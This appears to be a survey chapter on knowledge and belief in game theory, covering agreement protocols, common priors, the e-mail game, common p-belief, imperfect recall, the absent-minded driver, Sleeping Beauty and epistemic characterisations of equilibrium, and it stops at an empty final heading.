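In 1982 John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis studied how agents whose probabilities differ can come to agree. In their best-known example there are nine equally likely worlds, numbered 1 to 9, and the event E is {3, 4}. Alice's cells are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}. Bob's are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}. The actual world is 1, and they take turns to announce their probability for E:

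| Speaker | Worlds the speaker considers possible | Announcement | Worlds left for a listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | 1 to 6 |
| Bob | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/2 | 1 to 4 |
| Alice | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | 1 to 3 |
| Bob | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | 1 to 3 |

Alice's first announcement rules out worlds 7, 8 and 9, where she would have said 0. In worlds 5 and 6 Bob would now say 0, so his answer of 1/2 rules these out. Alice then repeats her number. This rules out world 4, where she would now be certain of E and would say 1, so Bob agrees with her.

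Alice and Bob each knew the other's number before either spoke. Bob says 1/2 in every world Alice considers possible, and Alice says 1/3 in every world Bob considers possible. But Bob considers world 4 possible, and in that world Alice would not know whether he would say 1/2 or 0. Players with a common prior can therefore have mutual knowledge of a disagreement, but not common knowledge of it.

Agents can agree without having pooled their information. Suppose Alice sees one fair coin and Bob another, and E is the event that the coins match. Each gives E probability 1/2 whatever they see, so they can exchange these probabilities forever without learning anything. If they showed each other the coins, both would know whether E occurred.

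### Is a common prior reasonable?

With a common prior, agents can have different beliefs only because they have different information. An exercise in *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) shows how a common prior constrains the beliefs of three people. The first thinks world c is three times as likely as b, and e four times as likely as d. The second thinks c and d are equally likely, and the third thinks e and f are equally likely. Any common prior must then make f twelve times as likely as b. So the second person, who also cannot tell b from f, must give b a probability of 1/13 when those are the only two worlds they consider possible.

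Many theorists see no reason why players should share the same prior beliefs. *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium* (2015) collects several of their objections. Leonard Savage, who founded the modern theory of subjective probability, allowed two reasonable people with the same evidence to have different degrees of confidence. Stephen Morris argued in 1995 that it makes little sense to allow individual beliefs and then require identical priors. Aumann generally defended the assumption but conceded that it "is not a tautological consequence of the Bayesian approach".

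Another objection, raised by Faruk Gul and others, is that in many games the players have always had private information, so it is unclear what a common prior would describe. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, respond by translating the assumption into conditions on players' current beliefs.

Suppose Alice and Bob bet on a coin toss, and it is common knowledge that Alice gives heads probability 2/3 and Bob gives it 1/3. If Alice wins 1 from Bob on heads and pays him 1 on tails, each expects to gain 1/3, and this is also common knowledge. If they had a common prior, it could not be common knowledge that both expect to gain, by the averaging argument that proves Aumann's theorem.

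Conversely, if a finite structure whose worlds are all connected has no common prior, some bet like this exists. Every prior that fits Alice's beliefs is a weighted average of her distributions in her cells, and the same is true for Bob. If no average of hers equals one of his, some bet has a positive expected value under all of hers and a negative one under all of his.

Halpern (2002), in *Characterizing the common prior assumption*, expressed this condition in the logic of knowledge and probability. For two agents and any mutually exclusive formulas φ₁, …, φ_m, the axiom is

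¬C(a₁P_A(φ₁) + … + a_mP_A(φ_m) > 0 ∧ a₁P_B(φ₁) + … + a_mP_B(φ_m) < 0).

Each a_j is the amount that Alice wins from Bob if φ_j is true, negative if she loses. The sums are her expected winnings, first by her probabilities and then by his. The axiom therefore rules out common knowledge that both expect to profit. Halpern proved that such formulas distinguish finite structures with a common prior from those without one, but that no formulas in this language do so for infinite structures. The same axioms are still sound and complete in both the finite and infinite cases.

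This characterisation answers Gul's objection, since nobody has to imagine a time before the players had information. Savage's objection remains, because the characterisation gives no reason why actual people should satisfy the axiom.

The common prior assumption also has little effect on beliefs of limited depth. Lipman (1995), in *Approximately Common Priors*, starts with players whose priors differ but give positive probability to the same worlds. For any finite number of levels of belief about belief, he constructs a model with a common prior that gives the same beliefs up to that level. This result does not apply to Aumann's theorem because common knowledge involves every level.

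Players with a common prior and identical information can still disagree if language is ambiguous. In *Ambiguous Language and Common Priors*, Halpern and Kets (2014) show that players who interpret the same statement differently can form different beliefs, unless their information is common knowledge. For example, two farmers might both hear a forecast of "heavy rain" but have different amounts in mind.

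### The e-mail game

In the joint venture, Alice sends one message and Bob does not reply. Suppose instead that their computers confirm every message automatically. Bob's computer confirms Alice's message, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer has sent and decides whether to invest.

This is the electronic mail game, which Ariel Rubinstein published in 1989. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, analyse it with payoffs like those above, but let the loss be any large number. If each message gets lost with probability ε = 0.01, the possible worlds begin as follows:

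| Messages sent by Alice, by Bob | Conditions | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Bad | 0.1 |
| 1, 0 | Good | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 |
| 1, 1 | Good | 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0089 |
| 2, 1 | Good | 0.9 × 0.99² × 0.01 ≈ 0.0088 |

Suppose Alice has sent a message and received no answer. Either her message got lost, which has probability ε, or it arrived and Bob's answer got lost, which has probability (1 − ε)ε. Given that one of these happened, the probability that her own message got lost is

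ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1/(2 − ε).

This probability is always more than 1/2, however reliable the link is. With ε = 0.01 it is about 0.5025. Messages are rarely lost, but if Alice gets no reply, one must have been. It is more likely to be hers, because Bob's could be lost only if hers had arrived. The same formula applies to later messages and to Bob's confirmations.

Cooperation now unravels:

1. If Alice sees bad conditions, she stays out.
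2. If Bob has received nothing, he gives bad conditions a probability of about 0.92, so he stays out too.
3. If Alice has sent one message and heard nothing, she thinks it more likely than not that Bob has received nothing and will stay out. Investing would bring her at most about 0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 3, or −1.01, so she stays out.
4. If Bob has sent one confirmation and heard nothing, he thinks it more likely than not that Alice is in the position described in step 3. So he stays out.

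The same step applies after any number of messages, so in the only equilibrium neither player ever invests. This holds even though an average of 99 messages arrive before one gets lost, which gives the players dozens of levels of mutual knowledge that conditions are good. If ε were exactly 0, conditions would be common knowledge and both could invest.

In Morris and Shin's version, the argument works even if the conditions that favour staying out are unlikely, as long as they are more likely than the loss of a message. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* gives those conditions a probability of 0.51. According to *Faulty Communication*, the result also holds with more realistic timing of messages, and with more than two players who meet in public, as long as they never all meet together.

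### Certainty and self-interest

The proof about the two generals resembles this one, but it assumes that neither general will accept any risk of attacking alone. Alice and Bob will risk investing alone if the expected payoff is high enough. A planner who could give them orders could simply tell Alice to invest whenever conditions are good and Bob to invest whenever he has received a message. When conditions are good, this plan succeeds 99 per cent of the time.

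The plan fails because Alice prefers to stay out if she gets no confirmation. This happens less than 2 per cent of the time, but Bob has to allow for it, then Alice has to allow for his caution, and so on.

Morris and Shin identify two conditions for the failure. The players cannot commit before the messages go out, and their interests differ, since Alice would rather let Bob lose 3 alone than risk losing it herself. If a lone investment in good conditions cost both players 3, investing would be worthwhile for a player whenever the probability that the other invests was above 3/7. Alice's probability of 0.4975 would then be enough, and the plan would be an equilibrium.

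The e-mail result is also narrower than the theorem about the generals, which covers every way of exchanging messages. Alice and Bob can invest together if they switch off the confirmations. Morris and Shin call the automatic exchange a foolish way to communicate, but point out that people often cannot choose how they receive information. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme found in 1993 that the same unravelling occurs when each of two players receives a slightly inaccurate signal of the payoffs.

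Self-interest can disrupt coordination even when every message arrives. Suppose Alice's only message takes either no time or ε seconds, with equal probability, and the players have no shared clock. They earn or lose money for each second that they are active. If they were following orders, they could start at almost the same time. But when each player chooses when to start, Alice wants her delay after sending the message to be ε seconds longer than Bob's planned delay after receiving it, in case the message was slow. Bob wants his delay to equal Alice's, in case the message was fast. No pair of delays satisfies both, so neither ever starts.

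### Common p-belief

In 1989 Dov Monderer and Dov Samet identified common p-belief as the approximation of common knowledge that matters for games of incomplete information. An agent p-believes an event if they give it a probability of at least p. An event is common p-belief if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on.

Like common knowledge, common p-belief has an equivalent definition without the endless list. An event F is p-evident if everyone p-believes F whenever F is true. An event E is common p-belief at a world if that world belongs to some p-evident event F and everyone p-believes E at every world in F.

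Suppose Alice sends a single message and no confirmations follow. Let F be the event that the message arrives. When F occurs, Bob is certain of it and Alice gives it probability 0.99. So F is 0.99-evident, and it is common 0.99-belief that conditions are good. Since investing requires a confidence of only 3/4, both can invest whenever F occurs.

With automatic confirmations, good conditions are never common p-belief for any p of 1/2 or more. Suppose some p-evident event F made them common p-belief. F could not contain the world with bad conditions, because Alice recognises bad conditions when they occur. Take the world in F with the fewest messages. One of the players cannot tell this world from the one with one message fewer, and considers the one with fewer messages more likely. That world lies outside F, so this player gives F a probability below 1/2, which contradicts the assumption that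 F is p-evident.

This is why many levels of mutual knowledge do not help. After a thousand deliveries, the players know at many levels that conditions are good, but the chain still leads back through worlds where someone thinks the exchange more likely than not stopped one message earlier. A single message without confirmations gives them fewer levels of knowledge but 99 per cent confidence at every level.

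In *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, Morris (1999) shows that even many levels of high confidence may not be enough. He calls an event iterated p-belief if Alice p-believes it, Alice p-believes that Bob p-believes it, and so on along every alternating chain. Common p-belief requires each agent, at every level, to p-believe that both agents p-believe the previous level. This is stricter because someone can give each of two claims a probability of 0.9 but their conjunction only 0.8. For any p between 1/2 and 1, Morris constructs events that are iterated p-belief almost all the time but never common p-belief.

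Monderer and Samet's result covers games with finitely many players and actions. If each player would do strictly worse by changing their action in an equilibrium under common knowledge of the payoffs, it remains an equilibrium when the payoffs are only common p-belief, provided that p is close enough to 1. How close p must be to 1 depends on the payoffs.

The guarantee does not hold when players choose from a continuous range. Morris and Shin describe two friends who want to meet on a long street. They prefer to meet at an open-air bar at one end if it is dry and at a restaurant at the other end if it is wet. One sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is wrong with probability ε. Each does best to go to the average of the other's possible locations, weighted by probability.

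Suppose the friend with the forecast goes to places a distance d apart in dry and wet weather. The other friend's best reply is to choose places (1 − 2ε)d apart. The first friend's best reply to that is to choose places (1 − 2ε)²d apart, and in equilibrium this distance must equal d. If ε is small but above 0, this is possible only if d = 0, so both friends ignore the weather. Although a forecast that is right 99 per cent of the time makes the weather common 0.99-belief, the friends cannot use it.

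Agreement is less fragile than coordination. Monderer and Samet proved that if two agents with a common prior have common p-belief of their probabilities for an event, those probabilities differ by at most 2(1 − p). Zvika Neeman later halved this limit. Morris notes that essentially the same proof covers cases where the probabilities would be common p-belief if the agents ignored some of their information. So the confirmations that prevent Alice and Bob from investing together do not allow them to disagree much.

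## Games of imperfect information: what players know of earlier moves

In the joint venture, Alice and Bob each made one choice. In many other games players move in turn, and a player's knowledge depends on how many of the earlier moves they have seen. Game theorists draw such a game as a tree whose branches are moves, so that each position corresponds to the sequence of moves leading to it. In the standard definition, which Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, adopt, the tree also specifies:

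- who moves at each position, with "nature" making any chance moves at fixed probabilities;
- each player's payoff at the end of every complete play;
- each player's information sets, which group together the positions that the player cannot tell apart when choosing a move.

All positions in an information set must offer the same moves, since otherwise the player could tell them apart by looking at the options.

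In chess every information set contains a single position, so chess is a game of perfect information. Poker is a game of imperfect information, because players do not see the cards that others receive.

Harsanyi showed how to convert incomplete information, such as uncertainty about the payoffs, into imperfect information. He added an opening move in which nature chooses every player's type, and each player sees only their own. In the joint venture with a single message, nature chooses w₀, w₁ or w₂, Alice moves, and Bob then moves without seeing her choice. If he has no message, his information set contains four positions, because nature may have chosen w₀ or w₁ and Alice may have invested or stayed out. The new game thus represents Bob's uncertainty about whether conditions are good as uncertainty about nature's move.

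### From a tree to a system

Suppose now that conditions are certainly good, and Alice chooses first and Bob second, without seeing her choice. Each of the four complete plays becomes a run. When Bob has to move, his local state is the same in all four runs, so he does not know what Alice chose. His information set of two positions becomes a set of four points, because two runs pass through each position.

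This system contains every play that the rules allow. One can also generate a system from the players' strategies, as from protocols. If Alice's strategy is to invest, and every run of the system follows it, Bob knows that she has invested even though he saw nothing. His information set in the tree still contains both positions because it describes what he can observe, not what he can infer from her strategy.

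### What information sets leave out

A player has perfect recall if, at any two positions in the same information set, the player has passed through the same information sets and made the same moves. Harold Kuhn introduced the distinction between perfect and imperfect recall in 1953, and for decades game theorists mostly ignored games without perfect recall. With perfect recall, a plan that is best at the start remains best as the player carries it out. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) showed how badly this can fail when recall is imperfect.

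In one of their examples, nature moves left or right with equal probability, and a single player sees which. The player can stop and receive 2, or continue. A player who continues forgets nature's move and must guess it. Suppose the player receives 3 for correctly guessing "left", 4 for correctly guessing "right", and nothing for a wrong guess.

The best plan is to stop if nature moves left, and to continue and guess "right" if nature moves right, which earns 3 on average. But if nature moves left, continuing and guessing "left" would earn 3, while stopping earns only 2. Should the player then change the plan?

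Halpern replied in *On Ambiguities in the Interpretation of Game Trees* (1997), and Halpern and Moses, in *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Games Using Knowledge-Based Programs*, restate the argument. The answer depends on facts about the player that the tree leaves out:

| Can the player change the plan after seeing nature's move? | What the player remembers when guessing | What happens after "left" | Average payoff |
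|---|---|---|---|
| No | The original plan | The player stops and gets 2 | 3 |
| Yes | The current plan | The player continues, guesses "left" and gets 3 | 3.5 |
| Yes | Only the original plan | The player continues, guesses "right" and gets 0 | 2 |

In the second row, a player who remembers changing the plan can infer that nature moved left. The two positions where the player guesses are in one information set, but the player's local state differs between them, and so does the guess. Even a player who cannot change the plan, but remembers it, knows on reaching the guess that nature moved right, because the original plan continues only after "right". The tree does not show this knowledge.

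Halpern therefore proposed using the tree to describe the rules of the game, and runs and local states to describe the players' information. A strategy then assigns moves to local states instead of information sets, and the modeller has to decide whether a local state includes the player's current plan.

People sometimes remember what they decided and forget why, so a player may remember a changed plan but forget nature's move, although one may object that the plan serves as a reminder of it. In a reply to their critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) give the example of an officer who can see the enemy and cannot describe its position to the artillery, but may still be able to send the order to fire. Halpern and Pass, in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, rule out changes of plan by assuming that players choose their strategies before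 the game and stay committed to them.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein call a player absent-minded if one information set contains two positions on the same path, so that the player cannot tell whether he has already moved. In their best-known example, a man sits in a bar planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a dangerous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and if he takes neither, he ends up at a motel (payoff 1). The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another.

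If he always exits he gets 0, and if he never does he gets 1. He can do better by leaving the choice to chance. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p², so he expects

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now suppose he has reached an exit. Under this plan he reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three. Three in five of the exits he comes to are therefore first exits, so he gives probability 3/5 to being at the first. If he can choose a new p for this exit and any later one, he expects

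3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4(1 − p) + p).

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8. Keeping to p = 2/3 would give only 1.6. He seems to have a reason to change his plan, although he has learned nothing, since he was certain to reach an exit.

| Probability of continuing | Reason for choosing it | Average payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | It is the best plan in the bar | 4/3 |
| 1/3 | It looks best at an exit to a driver who had planned on 2/3 | 1 |
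| 4/9 | It is the only plan that he would not want to change at an exit | 32/27, or about 1.19 |

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny any inconsistency. They argue that the driver at an exit controls only what he does there, and must take his behaviour at the other exit as given. Suppose he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit. His expected payoff from exiting now is 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. His expected payoff from continuing is 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1, which is also 8/5. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon the plan.

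Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, objects to the tree, arguing that no information set should contain two positions on one path. He replaces the driver with two agents, either of whom may act first. If both must behave alike, the equilibrium is again to continue with probability 2/3. In another equilibrium, one agent always exits and the other always continues, which earns 2 on average. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the original driver cannot achieve this.

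Halpern considered a driver who reconsiders only at the first exit and is therefore certain where he is when he does, so the calculation is the same as in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein find this assumption hard to make sense of. A driver might infer from wanting to change the plan that he is at the first exit, but then he should also draw conclusions from not wanting to change it.

Barton Lipman described another possibility, in which the driver assumes he will make the same choice at any later exit as he makes now. This leads to 4/9. Piccione and Rubinstein think that several of these assumptions are reasonable and that decision theory provides no basis for choosing between them, although they accept that committing to the original plan is best. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) similarly separates the story, which is not contradictory, from the formal models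 of it.

The case for 2/3 does not depend on settling this dispute. Since the driver's local state is the same at both exits, any rule he follows gives the same p at both, and no such rule earns more than 4/3 per trip on average. How he should reason at the exit is less clear. The method of Aumann and colleagues gives the right answer here, but it also accepts bad plans in other problems. Suppose a player moves twice, forgets the first move, and does well only if the two moves match. If the player's plan is the worse of two matching pairs, changing either move alone makes the outcome worse, so the method accepts the plan.

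With several players, imperfect recall can also eliminate equilibria. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) gives examples with two players and only two options per decision that have no Nash equilibrium if players randomise separately at each decision. In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (2018), Lambert, Marple and Shoham take the approach in which players control only their present move, extend it to games with many players, and prove that the resulting equilibria always exist.

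### Sleeping Beauty

The driver's belief that he is at the first exit with probability 3/5 is open to dispute. Philosophers know the issue from the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga made famous in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget Monday, and wake her again on Tuesday. The problem is how confident she should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads.

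In *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, Halpern models the experiment with two runs, one for heads and one for tails, each with probability 1/2. Beauty has the same local state at all three wakings. The probabilities of the runs do not determine her probabilities for these three points, so Halpern compares two rules for assigning them. One divides each run's probability among its wakings. The other gives every waking the full probability of its run, then rescales so that the total is 1.

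| Waking | Dividing the run's probability | Counting every waking in full |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails, Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The equal split between the two tails wakings is an extra assumption, which does not affect the answer of 1/2 for heads.

Elga argued for 1/3 on the grounds that if Beauty learned that it was Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely, which requires the two Monday wakings to have the same probability. Halpern answers that she does not learn that it is Monday. If one adds runs where someone tells her the day, dividing also gives heads a probability of 1/2 once she hears that it is Monday. In the runs where nobody tells her, her probability for heads on the supposition that it is Monday is 2/3, so supposing that it is Monday is different from learning it.

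Frequencies do not settle the matter, since the coin lands heads in half of the experiments but only a third of the wakings follow heads. Bets do not settle it either. If Beauty can win a dollar at every waking by naming the right side, she should say "tails", because she then wins twice when she is right. If the bet pays only once per experiment, she should be indifferent. Halpern shows that, whichever rule she follows, someone can construct bets that guarantee her a loss of $5, depending on whether the bets pay per waking or per experiment.

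Halpern finds better support for 1/2 in how beliefs change. By the counting rule, Beauty's probability for heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3 when she wakes, although she knew all along that she would wake. If heads has probability 0.99 but tails leads to 9,900 wakings, the counting rule makes her 99 per cent sure of tails whenever she wakes. Halpern proves that with the dividing rule and perfect recall, an agent's probabilities for whole runs always change by ordinary conditioning on what the agent learns. Supporters of 1/3 can reply that Beauty does learn something when she wakes, that she is awake now, and that conditioning on whole runs leaves out this kind of information.

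The problem can arise without forgetting. Suppose a woman who cannot sense time passing waits for one round if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. She forgets nothing, but she too has the same local state at one point of the heads run and two points of the tails run. Halpern therefore attributes the problem to asynchrony. In a synchronous system, no run passes through an information set twice, so the two rules always give the same result.

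Piccione and Rubinstein considered both rules for the driver. Counting every exit in full gives his belief of 3/5, while dividing gives 2/3. With a belief of 2/3, exiting and continuing are no longer equally good in the calculation by Aumann and colleagues. Exiting is worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so the driver would want to abandon the best plan.

### Knowing that one can win and knowing how

Players may also be unsure which of their strategies will work. Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced alternating-time temporal logic for such questions in 1997. Its formula ⟨⟨G⟩⟩φ means that the group G has a strategy that guarantees φ, whatever the other players do. In its basic form, the logic assumes that all players see the complete state of the game.

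Without that assumption the formula becomes ambiguous. Suppose a burglar has one attempt at a safe with a four-digit code that she does not know. Two claims about her are easy to confuse:

- **She knows that a winning strategy exists:** for every world she considers possible, some code opens the safe there.
- **She knows which strategy wins:** some code opens the safe in every world she considers possible.

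A burglar who does not know a safe's code has a winning strategy, which is to enter the right code, but she does not know how to open the safe. To know how, she needs a strategy that succeeds from every point she cannot distinguish from the actual one. A strategy that prescribes the same move wherever she has the same information may still be a guess. For example, "Enter 4071" meets this condition and opens the safe if 4071 happens to be the code. A group can also have the knowledge in distributed form, for example if Anna knows the first two digits and Bob the last two.

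Whether a player has a strategy or only knows that one exists can depend on memory. If the burglar has unlimited attempts and remembers which codes she has tried, she knows how to open the safe, because she can start at 0000 and work upwards. If her local state is the same after every failure, any deterministic strategy makes her enter the same code every time.

Memory also makes the logic much harder for a computer to use. Given a finite model of a game, the difficulty of deciding whether a formula of this logic is true depends on what the players see and remember:

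| What players see and remember | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Everything | Polynomial time |
| Part of the state, with moves based only on the current observation | Decidable, but at least as hard as NP |
| Part of the state, with perfect recall, when every group in the formula has one member | Decidable in exponential time |
| Part of the state, with perfect recall, when groups may have several members who see different things | No algorithm exists |

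Without memory, a player in a finite game has only finitely many strategies, and a computer can try them all. A single player with perfect recall has infinitely many strategies, but only needs to track which states are still possible, and there are finitely many sets of states. Two partners who see different things must each also consider what the other has seen, what the other thinks they have seen, and so on. Cătălin Dima and Ferucio Țiplea proved in 2011 that this makes it undecidable, in general, whether the partners can succeed. Their proof constructs games in which the partners can succeed only by imitating the steps of an arbitrary computer program.

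### Players who are unaware of some moves

Harsanyi's conversion assumes that players know every move that anyone could make. Halpern and Rêgo drop this assumption, which is often unrealistic. For instance, customers may not know that they can lodge a complaint, and an army may not know about its enemy's new weapon.

In their main example, Alice can stop the game, which gives both players 1, or pass the move to Bob. He can then play "down", which gives Alice 2 and Bob 3, or "across", which gives Alice 0 and Bob 2. In one Nash equilibrium, Alice passes and Bob plays down. But if it has never occurred to Alice that Bob could play down, she expects 0 from passing, so she stops the game.

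To represent this, Halpern and Rêgo use several trees instead of one. One tree describes the actual game, including what each player is aware of at each position. Each of the others describes the game as a player sees it. A function specifies, for every position in every tree, which tree the player to move believes is the actual game and which information set the player thinks they are in.

Suppose both players are in fact aware of everything, but Alice thinks that Bob is unaware of "down" with probability p. Three trees are then needed:

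- **The real game** contains all the moves.
- **Alice's game** begins with a move by nature that makes Bob unaware with probability p and aware otherwise.
- **The unaware Bob's game** has no move "down", and in it Alice has not heard of that move either.

A player's information set can no longer be read in the usual way, as the positions the player considers possible, because in the real game it may contain a position that results from a move the player has never thought of. Halpern and Rêgo therefore define an information set as the positions where the player has the same local state, meaning that the player has received the same signals.

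The definition of a strategy also has to change, because players cannot plan for discovering a move they have never imagined. Halpern and Rêgo give each player a separate strategy for every tree that the player might take to be the real game. In a generalised Nash equilibrium, each of these strategies is a best response in its own tree.

In the example, an unaware Bob plays across. If an aware Bob plays down, Alice expects 2(1 − p) from passing, so she passes if p is below 1/2 and stops if it is above. When she stops, both players get 1, although both are aware of the moves that would have given Alice 2 and Bob 3. For every p, there is also an equilibrium in which Bob would play across even if aware. Alice therefore stops, and Bob loses nothing by his choice because he never gets to move.

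Halpern and Rêgo prove that every game of this kind has a generalised Nash equilibrium. They combine all the trees into one ordinary game, in which nature first chooses a tree. They treat Bob when he knows of "down" and Bob when he doesn't as different players, each of whom cares only about the payoffs in the tree he believes describes the game. The Nash equilibria of this ordinary game correspond exactly to the generalised equilibria of the original.

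People sometimes suspect that there are moves they do not know about. Halpern and Rêgo represent this suspicion with a "virtual" move, followed by the player's estimate of its outcome. Chess programs similarly stop searching after a number of moves and estimate the value of the position. An army that suspects its enemy has an unknown weapon can weigh that possibility and may decide to offer peace. The same method covers players with false beliefs about the payoffs or about whose turn it is, even if no common prior fits their beliefs.

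It is less clear why players should reach such an equilibrium. Theorists often justify a Nash equilibrium by supposing that players have learned from experience what others do. But if Alice passes and Bob makes a move she had never thought of, she becomes aware of it and will see the next game differently. An equilibrium that depends on her being unaware of a move can last only until someone's play reveals it to her.

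## What players must know about each other's rationality

Players might reach an equilibrium through experience, or they might work out what to do from knowing that everyone involved is rational. Determining how much they can work out from this knowledge first requires defining what it means for a player to be rational at a particular world.

A strategy is a best response to a player's beliefs if no other strategy has a higher expected payoff given those beliefs. A player is rational at a world if the strategy they play there is a best response to their beliefs there. In an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, Alice and Bob each choose left or right. Alice gets 3 if both choose left, 1 if both choose right and nothing if they differ. She assigns probability 0.9 to Bob choosing left, so left is her best response, with an expected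 payoff of 2.7 compared with 0.1 for right.

Whether Bob is rational depends on how his choice fits his beliefs. Suppose he simply wants to match Alice, and she considers three cases possible:

- With probability 0.5, he is sure she will choose left, and he chooses left.
- With probability 0.4, he thinks she will probably choose right, but he chooses left.
- With probability 0.1, he thinks she will probably choose right, and he chooses right.

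Alice is 90 per cent confident about what Bob will do, but only 60 per cent confident that he is rational.

### What the prior adds

Halpern and Moses (2018), in *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality*, review three earlier results about players who choose their strategies at the same time. Each world specifies a strategy for every player. Each player has a prior over the worlds, learns only their own strategy, and updates the prior accordingly. If every player is rational at every world, rationality is common knowledge. What the players can then do depends on their priors, as this game shows:

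| | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays top | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Alice plays bottom | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Bottom is a best response for Alice if she thinks Bob is at least as likely to play left as right, and top is a best response if she thinks he is at least as likely to play right as left. Bob should play right if he expects Alice to play top, and left if he expects her to play bottom.

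**Different priors.** Common knowledge of rationality alone allows exactly the rationalizable strategies. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about the other players' strategies, which are themselves best responses to some beliefs, and so on. All four strategies in this game (top and bottom for Alice, left and right for Bob) are rationalizable. Alice may play bottom because she is sure that Bob will play left, while Bob plays right because he is sure that she will play top. Both then get nothing, although both are rational.

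If the players share a common prior, that prior is a correlated equilibrium. It works as if a mediator picked a combination of strategies at random and told each player only their own part. Suppose the mediator picks (top, left), (top, right) or (bottom, left) with equal probability. If Alice hears "top", she thinks left and right are equally likely and expects 2 from either of her strategies. If she hears "bottom", she knows that Bob will play left, so bottom earns her 4 and top only 3. Neither she nor Bob has a reason to disobey, and each gets 8/3 on average.

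The common prior limits how often the players misjudge each other. Since Alice plays bottom only if she thinks left is at least as likely as right, (bottom, right) cannot be more likely than (bottom, left) under the prior.

If the players have a common prior and choose independently, the result is a Nash equilibrium. Independence means that a player's strategy carries no information about what the others will do. The mediator's plan violates this, because Alice is sure of Bob's choice when she hears "bottom" but not when she hears "top". In one Nash equilibrium of this game, each player chooses by tossing a separate fair coin. All four combinations then have probability 1/4, and each player gets 2 on average, which is less than with the mediator.

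### Nash equilibrium without common knowledge of rationality

In 1995 Aumann and Adam Brandenburger showed that players can be in a Nash equilibrium without common knowledge of rationality. The proof takes one step for two players who do not randomise. If each is rational and knows the other's strategy, each plays a best response to it, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

Neither player has to know that the other is rational. Suppose Alice plays bottom, Bob plays left, and each knows the other's strategy. Alice may still be unsure whether Bob knows hers. If he expected her to play top, left would be a mistake, so she can't rule out that he is irrational.

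This is consistent with the result about common priors. As Halpern and Moses explain, that result is that every Nash equilibrium has some model in which the players' rationality is common knowledge. The same equilibrium can have other models in which their rationality is not common knowledge.

Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions are demanding in a different way. It is hard to see how players could know each other's choices before anyone has moved. With three or more players, their theorem also assumes a common prior and common knowledge of the probabilities players assign to each other's choices.

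### Positions that players should never reach

When players move in turn, a Nash equilibrium can depend on a plan that nobody would carry out. In one equilibrium of Halpern and Rêgo's game, for example, Alice stops because Bob plans to play across if she passes. But if he had to move, he would prefer down.

One can exclude such plans by requiring players to be rational at every information set. But Bob's beliefs at his move should come from conditioning on an event with probability 0, which is undefined. Halpern and Moses solve this with infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than every positive real number. If Alice passes by mistake with infinitesimal probability ε, Bob can condition on having to move. Playing down then gives him 3 and playing across only 2, so playing across is irrational, and the equilibrium in which Alice stops disappears.

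The infinitesimal probabilities of mistakes hardly affect beliefs at positions that players expect to reach, but they determine beliefs elsewhere. Suppose Bob moves only if Alice makes one of two mistakes, and he cannot see which. If both have probability ε, he thinks them equally likely. If one has probability ε and the other ε², he is almost certain that she made the one with probability ε.

Game theorists had already proposed several kinds of equilibrium that require good play at every information set. Halpern and Moses characterise three of them for finite games with perfect recall. In each case, the players' common prior comes from strategies that give every move a positive probability and differ only infinitesimally from the equilibrium. The three characterisations differ in which kind of rationality is common knowledge.

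Suppose Alice can press a button at the next step or leave it to Bob. Both get a payoff of 1 if someone presses it and 0 otherwise, and each has an infinitesimal probability of failing to press it.

| Equilibrium | What is common knowledge | Who presses the button |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Each move is best, given that anyone may slip later, including the player who makes it | Whoever is less likely to slip |
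| Quasi-perfect | Each player's whole remaining strategy is best, given that the others may slip | Alice, who ignores her own future slips |
| Sequential | Either of the above, but infinitesimal losses do not count | Either player |

If Alice could press the button immediately, only sequential equilibrium would allow her to leave it to Bob. The difference between requiring one move to be best and requiring a whole strategy to be best is easy to miss. In 2009 Halpern published a characterisation of perfect equilibrium that required the whole remaining strategy to be best, but he later pointed out that this condition describes quasi-perfect equilibrium.

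### One program for several kinds of equilibrium

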